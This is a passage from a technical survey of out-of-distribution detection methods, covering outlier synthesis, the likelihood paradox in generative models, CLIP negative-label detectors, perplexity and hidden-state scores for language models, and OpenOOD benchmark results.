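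A developer without a suitable collection of outliers can generate them. One early method trains the classifier together with a generative adversarial network, which produces images near the boundaries between classes. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose only from 88.1% to 89.6%. Training the same classifier further on real outliers raised AUROC to 97.2%.

VOS (virtual outlier synthesis; Du et al., 2022) generates outliers as feature vectors instead of images. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, draws many samples from it and keeps the least probable ones. If the Gaussian had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, for example, VOS might draw 10,000 points and keep the few that are more than 3.5 from the mean. The network then learns to give these points a lower energy score than real features.

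VOS depends on the Gaussian assumption that Sun and colleagues rejected when they tested it on trained features. Non-parametric outlier synthesis (NPOS), introduced in 2023, does not need that assumption. It picks training features whose nearest neighbours are far away, samples new points around those features and keeps the points farthest from the training data.

In a comparison by Abbas and colleagues on CIFAR-100, VOS had a mean FPR95 of 62.8%. This was better than the energy score's 71.8% but about the same as the 62.9% of nearest-neighbour detection, which needs no special training.

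Another option is to add a "none of these" class to the classifier and train it to choose that class for outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this worked less well than training it to make uniform predictions on them. This may be because outliers have no common appearance, so one class has to cover everything from emojis to mountains.

### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

A system in use collects unfamiliar inputs at no extra cost, but they arrive mixed with familiar ones and without labels. If a fraction $\pi$ of them are OOD, their distribution is

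$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}$$

WOODS, a method from 2022, trains on this mixture directly. Medix first tries to pick out the outliers, using gradients:

1. It averages the loss gradients of the labelled training images to get a reference gradient.
2. It computes a gradient for each unlabelled image, with the predicted class in place of the missing label, and takes the median of each gradient entry over all these images.
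3. It removes the images whose individual removal would bring the median closest to the reference, then repeats the step until further removals make little difference.
4. It trains a two-way detector to separate the labelled images from the removed ones.

Suppose the gradient has a single entry, the reference is 0.2, and five unlabelled images have gradients of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 2 and 3. Their median is 0.3. Removing either of the last two images moves the median to 0.25, while removing the image at 0.3 moves it to 1.1. Medix therefore removes the last two, which brings the median to 0.2, the same as the reference. Removing the image at 2 has the same effect as removing the one at 3 because a median depends on which side of it a value lies, not on how far away the value is.

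With CIFAR-100 as the training data, Medix had a mean FPR95 of 5.4%, compared with 6.7% for WOODS, 14.3% for outlier exposure on the same mixtures and 42.8% for ASH, the best method without unlabelled data. In these tests, however, the outliers in the mixture came from the same dataset as the test outliers. When the mixture contained assorted web images and the test outliers were house numbers, FPR95 was 41.3% for Medix and 69.4% for WOODS, but their AUROCs were nearly the same, at 87.3% and 86.8%. For an ImageNet classifier tested on Textures, WOODS did better than Medix, with an FPR95 of 5.4% against 7.5%.

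The choice of filter matters. When Abbas and colleagues selected candidate outliers by low top probability and left the rest of the method unchanged, FPR95 on house numbers rose from 0.2% to 35.4% for the CIFAR-100 classifier. They also chose how many images to remove at each step, between 4,000 and 20,000, to maximise detection performance, which a user without labelled outliers could not do.

Their theorems give little assurance for ordinary use. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, the bound on the share of familiar images wrongly removed contains the term $\pi/(1-\pi)$, and the bound on the share of outliers missed contains $(1-\pi)/(2\pi)$. A share cannot exceed 1, so the first bound is informative only when $\pi$ is below one half, and the second only when $\pi$ is above one third. The main experiments used $\pi = 0.5$. If one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, the second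 term is 49.5, and the bound doesn't limit the share of outliers missed.

### Flagging improbable inputs

A generative model can assign each input $x$ a probability density $p(x)$, also called its likelihood. The natural detector flags inputs whose likelihood is low. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the preceding ones and multiplies the probabilities. A normalizing flow such as Glow uses a reversible network $f$ to turn the image into a vector that should follow a standard Gaussian:

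$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term accounts for how much the network stretches or compresses the space around $x$. Training raises the density of the training images. Total probability must equal 1, so one would expect the density elsewhere to be low.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found the opposite for some pairs of datasets. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more probable image.

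| Glow trained on | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

The CIFAR-10 model assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers, which were not in its training data, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. The gap was 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 pixel values, or about 3,300 bits per image. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model, had the same problem, and averaging five Glow models did not help. However, a model trained on house numbers correctly assigned a lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

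Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the spread of the pixel values. In a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the log-density of a point is a constant minus $x^2/2$. The $x^2/2$ term averages 0.5 for data drawn from that Gaussian but only 0.125 for data with the same mean and a variance of 0.25, so the less varied data have the higher likelihood. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images and vary less. An approximate calculation for a simplified version of Glow gives house numbers the higher likelihood whatever the model's weights. When the researchers made images greyer, which reduces their variance, the likelihood rose. An image of one uniform colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

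Outlier exposure can reduce the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, to give outliers a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 images by a fixed margin. AUROC on house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%, which is still weak for images so different from the training data.

### Why the densest point is almost never sampled

The same models never generate images of house numbers, although they assign these images high likelihoods. This is possible because the probability that a sample lands in a region depends on the region's volume as well as its density.

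In a Gaussian with 3,072 independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest at the centre. But samples vary little in length, like the Gaussian feature vectors described earlier, and nearly all of them lie about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55, from the centre. The density there is lower by a factor of about $e^{1536}$, but the much larger volume at that distance more than compensates. If the centre is a plain grey image, the model assigns that image the highest density but almost never produces it.

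The region where samples actually fall is the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. For a batch of $M$ inputs, their test computes

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m) - \hat H\right|$$

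where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training data. It flags the batch if the result exceeds a threshold set on held-out familiar data.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while wrongly flagging 1% of batches of familiar images. It needs a batch because the likelihoods of single familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, but a deployed system often has to judge one image at a time. In a mixed batch, an image whose likelihood is too high can also cancel out one whose likelihood is too low.

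Larger batches do not always help. The test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 when the outliers were CIFAR-100 images. When Glow was trained on CelebA, a collection of faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images matched those of the faces so closely that no threshold could separate them. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that the typicality argument needs a sequence of independent, identically distributed values, which may be too hard to construct from limited data and an imperfect model.

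Other researchers dispute that typicality is the right explanation. Le Lan and Dinh argued in 2021 that likelihood rankings depend partly on an arbitrary choice of how to represent the data. Suppose $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If we record $y = x^2$ instead, the same two points have densities of 5 and 0.56, and a density threshold could now treat them differently. Li and colleagues go further and argue that even a perfect $p(x)$ does not measure whether an input is out-of-distribution.

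### Correcting the likelihood

Several repairs try to remove the part of the likelihood that reflects how simple an image is. The likelihood ratio, which Ren and others introduced in 2019, uses a second model trained on perturbed images:

$$S_{\text{ratio}}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x)$$

The perturbation is meant to destroy the content and leave general background statistics, which then cancel in the subtraction. The relative Mahalanobis distance later applied a similar idea to features. The method's weakness is the choice of perturbation. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that methods that use perturbed inputs as stand-in outliers fail on certain datasets.

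The complexity correction by Serrà and others (2020) uses an ordinary image compressor in place of the second model. With $L(x)$ for the compressed size in bits, the score is

$$S_{\text{complexity}}(x) = \log_2 p(x) + L(x)$$

Simple images compress well, so the added term raises their scores less. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph compresses to 5 bits per dimension and an image of a house number to 3. With Glow's average likelihoods, their scores are 5 − 3.46 = 1.54 and 3 − 2.39 = 0.61, so the photograph correctly ranks higher.

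Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, attribute the paradox to the number of directions in which images can vary. For example, a model could place nearly all its probability on a thin sheet and one millionth on a thin line far away. Both are $10^{-7}$ thick and extend about one unit in their long directions. The line is long in one direction instead of two, so its volume is ten million times smaller. Its density is therefore ten times that of the sheet, even though only one sample in a million comes from it.

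Their detector therefore estimates the local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the model's density extends around an input. It accepts an input only if both the likelihood and this dimension are high. In a flow, the estimate is the number of independent directions that the network stretches by more than a set amount when it turns a Gaussian vector back into an image.

They tested all these methods on the same trained models. The table also includes diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The figures are AUROC scores, and each arrow points from the training data to the outliers.

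| Score | Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CIFAR-10 → CelebA | SVHN → CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: likelihood | 7.3% | 6.3% | 39.1% | 98.7% |
| Flow: likelihood ratio | 66.6% | 29.9% | 39.6% | 30.2% |
| Flow: complexity correction | 93.9% | 83.5% | 47.9% | 77.1% |
| Flow: likelihood and dimension | 95.1% | 93.6% | 65.5% | 98.7% |
| Diffusion: likelihood | 24.0% | 6.4% | 36.0% | 99.6% |
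| Diffusion: reconstruction | 97.0% | 87.6% | 63.0% | 98.4% |
| Diffusion: likelihood and dimension | 91.2% | 94.4% | 64.8% | 99.6% |

The last column shows a drawback that earlier comparisons often left out. Plain likelihood works when the model learns from simple images and the outliers are complex, but both the likelihood ratio and the complexity correction make detection worse in that case. The formula for the complexity correction suggests that this happens because CIFAR-10 images compress less well than house numbers, so the added term raises the outliers' scores.

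The results for likelihood combined with dimension make the method look somewhat better than it would be in practice. The detector has two thresholds, and its AUROC uses the best pair for each false-alarm rate, which a user would need outliers to find. Scored this way, the method also cannot do worse than likelihood alone, because it can ignore the dimension. It still did poorly on faces, where a normalized autoencoder, a model built specially for outlier detection, reached 88.7%.

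### Reconstruction and denoising trajectories

The reconstruction score in the table, from Graham and others (2023), does not use likelihood. The method adds different amounts of noise to an image, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and measures how far the results are from the original. The model has learned to restore images like its training data, so it should restore similar images more accurately. Besides the diffusion model, the method uses a separate pretrained network to measure how similar the original and restored images look.

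*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) presents DISC, a method that keeps more of the information from this process. At each noise level, DISC compares the noisy image with the model's denoised version in several ways, including pixel error, visual similarity, texture and the strength of fine and coarse detail. It joins all the measurements into one vector. An isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, then learns from familiar images alone which vectors are normal.

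On CIFAR-10, DISC had a mean AUROC of 82.6%, better than reconstruction (75.3%) but worse than the Mahalanobis distance (84.2%). On ImageNet, it reached 74.0%, compared with 65.3% for the best classifier-based score. These averages mix two tasks. The CIFAR-10 outliers included mirrored images and images with some pixels blacked out, and the ImageNet outliers included corrupted pictures of known classes. These are covariate shifts, which most detectors are meant to accept.

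DISC's measurements can also help distinguish kinds of outlier, which is useful for an operator who wants to discard corrupted images but collect images of new classes for retraining. A small network trained on labelled examples identified the kind of outlier with 62.0% accuracy for ImageNet when it used DISC's measurements, compared with 33.7% when it used the combined scores of ten existing detectors. For CIFAR-10, the accuracies were almost equal, at 71.3% and 70.8%.

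Jaziri and colleagues prove a theorem that supports using several measurements. If many different inputs have the same score, shifting probability among them produces new distributions that the score cannot distinguish from the original. The same is true of a set of scores whenever different inputs match on all of them, so adding measurements reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The extra measurements also slow detection, since DISC has to run the denoising network at many noise levels for every input.

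## Detection with vision-language and large language models

Most of the detectors described so far compare an input, directly or indirectly, with a known training set. For a model trained on a large part of the internet, that set may be unavailable, and it is so broad that few inputs are entirely new. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small language model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain practically no spelling mistakes, so adding a mistake to a story makes it unlike the training data. The same change would not reliably produce a new kind of input for a commercial model, which has certainly seen misspelt text.

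### In-distribution relative to what?

For broadly trained models, researchers usually define "in-distribution" by the task. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) define the known classes as the list of names a user supplies. If the list contains only "cat" and "dog", a photograph of an airplane is OOD even if the model saw thousands of airplanes during training. For language models, researchers usually define "in-distribution" by a collection of texts, such as the fine-tuning data or examples of the requests a system should handle.

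These models are also trained in several stages, and an input can resemble the data from one stage but not another. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming request in an unusual format. The request may resemble the text used in pretraining but not the instructions used in fine-tuning, so the model may have the necessary knowledge and still fail to follow it.

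An input can therefore be OOD for a task and still be easy for the model. If someone asks a bank's chatbot for a soup recipe, a detector fitted to banking questions should flag the request, even though the underlying model could probably answer it well.

### Matching images to class names

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, has one encoder for images and another for text. It learned from 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and its description similar vectors, so a user can build a classifier from class names alone. The text encoder turns a sentence for each class, such as "this is a photo of a dog", into a vector, and the classifier picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. Zero-shot OOD detection adds a check for unknown classes without using any training images from the task.

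Maximum concept matching (MCM), the method of Ming and colleagues, applies softmax to the similarities $s_k$ and takes the highest probability:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_k \frac{\exp(s_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

MCM had a mean FPR95 of 42.7% with ImageNet's class names, a temperature $T$ of 1, and outliers from iNaturalist, Textures and two collections of scenes. Using the highest similarity without softmax gave 69.1%, although scores that skip softmax often do better for ordinary classifiers. Ming and colleagues explain the difference by CLIP's training, which leaves outliers about equally similar to all the class names. The gap between the best match and the other class names is therefore more informative than the best match's similarity.

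Training on the task still helps. A classification layer trained on CLIP's image features reached an FPR95 of 35.9% with the energy score. With a larger CLIP model, FPR95 was 38.2% for MCM and 29.4% for energy.

### Adding the names of unwanted classes

MCM compares an image only with the known classes. NegLabel, which Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, also compares the image with 10,000 negative labels. These are the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database, that are most distant from the known class names. When measuring a word's distance, NegLabel ignores the very closest class names so that one odd class name does not exclude a useful word.

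The score is the share of the softmax total that goes to the known classes:

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{known}}\exp(s_k/T)}{\sum_{\text{known}}\exp(s_k/T)+\sum_{\text{negative}}\exp(s_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is 0.01, which greatly magnifies small differences in similarity. In the following invented example, "cat" and "dog" are the known classes, and "aircraft" and "harbour" are the negative labels.

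| Image | Cat | Dog | Aircraft | Harbour | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.520 | 1.00 |
| Cat and dog together | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| Airplane | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.510 | 0.00 |
| Handwritten digit | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.502 | 0.93 |

MCM ranks the airplane above the photograph of a cat and a dog, because that photograph matches both names equally well. NegLabel adds up the matches with the known classes, so the tie does not lower the photograph's score. The airplane strongly matches the negative label "aircraft", which reduces its NegLabel score to almost zero. The digit matches neither negative label well, so NegLabel gives it a high score.

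Using many negative labels makes accidental matches less important. Suppose each label matches 2% of familiar images and 5% of outliers, independently of the others. With 100 labels, a familiar image has about 2 matches and an outlier about 5, so chance often makes their counts similar. With 10,000 labels, the counts are about 200 and 500, and chance almost never closes the gap. Real labels overlap in meaning, so adding more eventually stops helping. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, FPR95 on ImageNet was 36.1% with 1,000 labels, 25.4% with 10,000 and 31.7% with 50,000.

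MCM's FPR95 on the same data was 43.9%. The largest improvement was on the iNaturalist plants, where FPR95 fell from 32.2% to 1.9%. On Textures, it fell only from 58.5% to 43.6%. The selection rule may also make near-OOD detection worse, because a word such as "fox" is close to "dog" and so is less likely to be chosen.

Later methods mostly change the list of negative labels. *NegRefine* (2025) refines it, and *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to correct bias in the selection. *NegAS* (2026), which detects unfamiliar objects within a scene, gets the labels from a language model instead of WordNet. Other methods learn text vectors for unknown classes or train on outlier images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classify these options in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*.

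### Why the best detector changes with the task

Most of these comparisons use ImageNet as the known data. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rankings hold on other datasets. They ran seven detectors with the same CLIP model on 17 datasets, and compared five of the detectors on CLIP and two other vision-language models. The table gives FPR95 for five detectors on six of the datasets. Mahalanobis uses CLIP's predictions instead of class labels.

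| Known data | MCM | Highest similarity | Energy | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61% | 75% | 97% | 96% | 47% |
| Bird species | 23% | 2% | 21% | 2% | 2% |
| Satellite images | 98% | 61% | 22% | 0% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 65% | 78% | 39% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits | 32% | 24% | 33% | 0% | 70% |
| Infographics | 87% | 100% | 100% | 81% | 49% |
| Mean of 16 datasets | 55.8% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 34.9% | 36.5% |

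The means exclude one texture dataset because the outliers included images from it. Mahalanobis had the best mean but was almost useless on ImageNet. Every detector accepted more than 80% of outliers on at least one dataset. The best of the five detectors also depended on the vision-language model for seven of the 13 datasets or groups of datasets.

De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals by separating two kinds of evidence. Level is the similarity to the best-matching class name, and sharpness is how far that similarity exceeds the average. In the invented example, the dog has a level of 0.30 and a sharpness of 0.04, while the photograph of both animals has a level of 0.28 and a sharpness of zero.

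MCM measures only sharpness, because softmax discards the overall level. At a temperature of 1, it ranks images almost exactly as LogitGap does. This works on ImageNet, where a familiar image usually has one clear match among a thousand names. Satellite images have no clear match because they look unlike the photographs that CLIP associates with the class names, so MCM cannot separate them from outliers. For the birds, level separates familiar images from outliers almost perfectly, probably because a bird photograph is fairly similar to the names of many bird species, which makes its level high but its best match less distinct.

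NegLabel also depends on whether its words describe the outliers. The lists chosen for other datasets shared 89.5% to 93.0% of their words with the ImageNet list. But compared with MCM, NegLabel lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet and raised it by 38.4 points on handwritten digits. De la Jara and colleagues attribute this difference to WordNet's coverage, not to the selection procedure. However, the procedure may also contribute, because it selects nearly the same words whatever the task.

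The claim that every detector fails somewhere needs qualifying because many of the datasets were tested against a shared pool of photographs that could include objects from the known classes. If the known data are drawings of dogs, this test counts accepting a photograph of a dog as an error, although it is correct under the usual definition of semantic shift. Using the highest similarity as the score gave an FPR95 above 80% only on clip art, paintings, sketches and infographics, where such overlap is possible. The overlap does not explain the failures of energy and Mahalanobis on ImageNet or of NegLabel and MCM on CIFAR-100, because those tests used standard benchmark outliers.

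The paper's fix converts the detector's score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among 1,000 unlabelled familiar images, then uses the lowest as the final score. An image at the 80th, 60th and 3rd percentiles scores 3, so one abnormal value is enough to flag it. On five standard tasks, this lowered MCM's mean FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5% and energy's from 68.0% to 32.1%. The researchers had developed the method on smaller versions of the same tasks. With MCM, average results improved on each of the three vision-language models, but 5 of the 15 individual results got worse.

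### Token probabilities and perplexity

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token given those before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\,|\,x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each had been one of four equally likely tokens. A detector negates the perplexity so that more predictable text scores higher.

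Perplexity carries some information about the training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that for the OLMo language models, whose training texts are public, a statement's perplexity correlated strongly with how often its short word sequences appeared in those texts.

Perplexity works less well as a detector when many answers are acceptable. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested a model fine-tuned to summarise BBC news articles on four other kinds of text. They measured the perplexity of the generated summary and how far the input's hidden states (the internal vectors for its tokens) were from those of the training articles. The table shows AUROC.

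| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit posts | Chat dialogues | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 41.7% | 52.9% | 82.6% | 77.9% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, input | 54.3% | 73.8% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 80.4% |
| Mahalanobis, input | 69.0% | 86.4% | 98.6% | 99.8% | 88.4% |
| AP-OOD, input | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.9% |

On CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity did worse than chance. Hofmann and colleagues point out that an article can have many good summaries. If ten are equally good, none can have a probability above 10%, even when the article is in-distribution. On English-to-French translation, where the wording is more constrained, perplexity had a mean AUROC of 72.3%, slightly above the 71.0% of the Mahalanobis distance on the input, though neither result is good.

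### Why low perplexity can mislead

A model can also assign a high probability to a useless answer. Hofmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a summariser trained on BBC articles often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this is easy to predict once the model has begun it, so its perplexity can be low even though it contains no information about the article.

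The perplexity of the question has a similar limitation. It measures how predictable the wording is, so fluent text tends to look familiar whether or not the model has the information it needs. "Who won yesterday's match?" consists of common words in a common order, but the answer cannot be in the training data of a model trained last year. A correct technical question full of rare names may have a much higher perplexity.

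Length is another confounder. Ten tokens with a probability of 1/8 each have a total log-probability of −20.8, while 100 tokens with a probability of 1/4 each have −138.6. The total makes the longer text look less familiar, although each of its tokens is more predictable. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over tokens, but some effects of length remain. The first tokens of a text are harder to predict because they have little context, and they make up a larger share of a short text.

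A likelihood ratio can remove some of the effect of general fluency. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares a fine-tuned model with the pretrained model it came from:

$$S(x) = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)$$

Suppose a model fine-tuned on medical notes assigns a log-probability of −40 to a medical sentence and −30 to a news sentence, while the pretrained model assigns them −60 and −29. The news sentence is more probable under the fine-tuned model, but the medical sentence has the higher log-likelihood ratio, 20 compared with −1. The pretrained model has the same role as the background model in the likelihood ratio for images. The score measures resemblance to the fine-tuning data and requires access to both models' probabilities.

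### Distances between hidden states

Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors need a single vector for each text. This is usually the average of the hidden states of all its tokens, but averaging can hide an anomaly. Hofmann and colleagues give an example in which each text has two tokens. The tokens lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in familiar texts, and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in unfamiliar ones. The averages are all close to (0, 0), so no distance between them can separate the two groups.

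AP-OOD replaces the plain average with weighted averages that it learns from familiar texts. For a direction $w$, a token with hidden state $z_i$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(\beta\,w\cdot z_i)$. With $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the first familiar token gets 98% of the weight, and the weighted average has an inner product of 1.93 with $w$. The two unfamiliar tokens get equal weight, and the inner product is 0. The detector uses many directions and measures how far these inner products are from those of the training texts. This method raised AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles from 69.0% to 97.5%.

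Better hidden states can also help. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) fits one Gaussian to the averaged hidden states of familiar texts, without class labels. It compares this method with ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the same vectors to judge whether an input is typical. The hidden states came from three sizes of Qwen3 and the older BERT. One test, CLINC150, contains requests to a digital assistant, some outside the supported tasks. The other, SST, uses film reviews as the familiar data and texts from other collections as outliers. The figures are AUROC.

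| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1% | 81.5% | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 86.7% | 86.1% | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 90.3% | 90.0% | 95.1% | 94.9% |

With the largest model, the two detectors were almost equal. Barkley and colleagues found the same pattern for images with DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. On near-OOD images for ImageNet-200, the AUROC gap between the detectors shrank from 9.3 points with the smallest model to 0.5 with the largest. They conclude that the choice of detector matters less as models improve. The evidence covers only two kinds of detector, and on SST the older BERT model with Mahalanobis still had the best result.

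Such a detector can run before the model starts its answer, since the model computes the prompt's hidden states anyway. ReSCOPED added 5.4 milliseconds for the largest Qwen3 model.

### When length or spread determines the ranking

Distances between hidden states can be misleading too. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested several hidden-state scores on small language models, with ordinary messages as the familiar data and spam, hate speech, toxic conversations or jailbreak prompts as outliers. He controlled for length by drawing equal numbers of familiar texts and outliers from each length range.

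One score measures how widely the tokens' hidden states scatter and how far they drift. After the texts were matched for length, its AUROC fell from 91.9% to 53.0% on spam and from 83.6% to 45.5% on jailbreak prompts, so most of its apparent success had come from differences in length. Another score rose from 52.8% to 80.5% on spam, so differences in length can also hide a useful signal. However, matching changes which texts are in the test, and one analysis kept only 30% of the spam data.

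A second problem remained after matching, which was that hateful messages tended to have smaller Mahalanobis distances than ordinary ones, so they were scored as more typical. Saghir computed the distances from nine features describing how a text's hidden states change from layer to layer. They detected hate speech with an AUROC of only 44.4%, below the 50% expected by chance, while a classifier trained on labelled examples with the same features reached 64.4%.

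A group's average squared distance from the reference is the squared distance of its centre plus its variance. Suppose familiar texts are centred at 0 with a variance of 4, and outliers are centred at 1 with a variance of 1. The average squared distance from 0 is then 4 for the familiar texts but only 2 for the outliers. The hateful messages showed this pattern, with a centre farther away but a tighter cluster. Generative models fail in a similar way when they give images of house numbers a higher likelihood than varied photographs.

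When Saghir artificially gave both groups the same spread, AUROC on hate speech rose to 54.5%, but on spam it fell from 74.2% to 63.6%. Equalizing the spread therefore does not always help, and it requires knowing which texts are outliers. The reversal also appeared on a separate collection of toxic comments and on ironic tweets, but not in ten other tests, where the distance did better than chance in five and was inconclusive in five. Hate speech and irony are common on the internet, so they are unfamiliar only relative to the chosen reference, and there is no particular reason to expect a distance detector to place them far away.

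### Gradients in language models

Gradient scores can be computed for language models, but they require a lot of memory. A single gradient for a model with four billion weights takes 8 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Researchers have tried gradients on narrower tasks. *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (2025) adapts GradNorm to search systems that find documents by comparing vectors. It uses the gradient norm of a contrastive loss to detect documents unlike those the system was trained on. Detecting them can show that the system needs an update before its search results have got worse.

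*Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a prompt's gradients with those of a few safe and unsafe reference prompts, ignoring the signs of the gradient entries. It shows that a large language model's gradients can separate safe from unsafe prompts with little data. But the method flags prompts that resemble known unsafe ones, so it probably won't flag a harmless prompt on an unfamiliar subject.

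## How the methods compare on shared benchmarks

Most of the figures so far come from papers in which researchers introduce a detector and choose the networks, outliers and settings for testing it. A shared benchmark fixes these choices for everyone. The usual one for image classifiers is OpenOOD v1.5, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2023 and which papers from 2026 still use.

### OpenOOD v1.5

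The benchmark has four standard tests, one each for models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet photographs and 1,305 scenes because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes. For ImageNet-1K, SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O are far-OOD.

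For detectors with adjustable settings, the software tries a range of settings and keeps the one with the best AUROC on a separate set of validation images. The outliers in this set are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet photographs for CIFAR, from 20 classes that do not occur in the test, and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 40 methods, some of which change the training. They averaged results over three training runs per network on the three smaller datasets, but had only one run per method on ImageNet-1K.

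The table gives AUROC for six post-hoc scores, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
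| GradNorm | 54.9% | 57.6% | 73.0% | 90.3% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

The ranking of the methods depends on the benchmark. Nearest neighbours performs best on CIFAR-10, where ASH and GradNorm do poorly. On ImageNet-1K, ASH is the best of the six, and GradNorm scores 90.3% on far-OOD images, up from 57.6% on CIFAR-10. On near-OOD images, nearest neighbours scores 2.6 points higher than the top probability for CIFAR-10 but 4.9 points lower for ImageNet-1K.

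Both the data and the network differ between the two halves of the table, so either could explain the reversals. The ImageNet-200 test helps separate them because it uses ImageNet photographs with a smaller network, ResNet-18. On far-OOD images, ASH reached 93.9% and GradNorm 84.3%. On near-OOD images, nearest neighbours again scored lower than the top probability (81.6% compared with 83.3%). The reversals therefore don't depend on the larger network.

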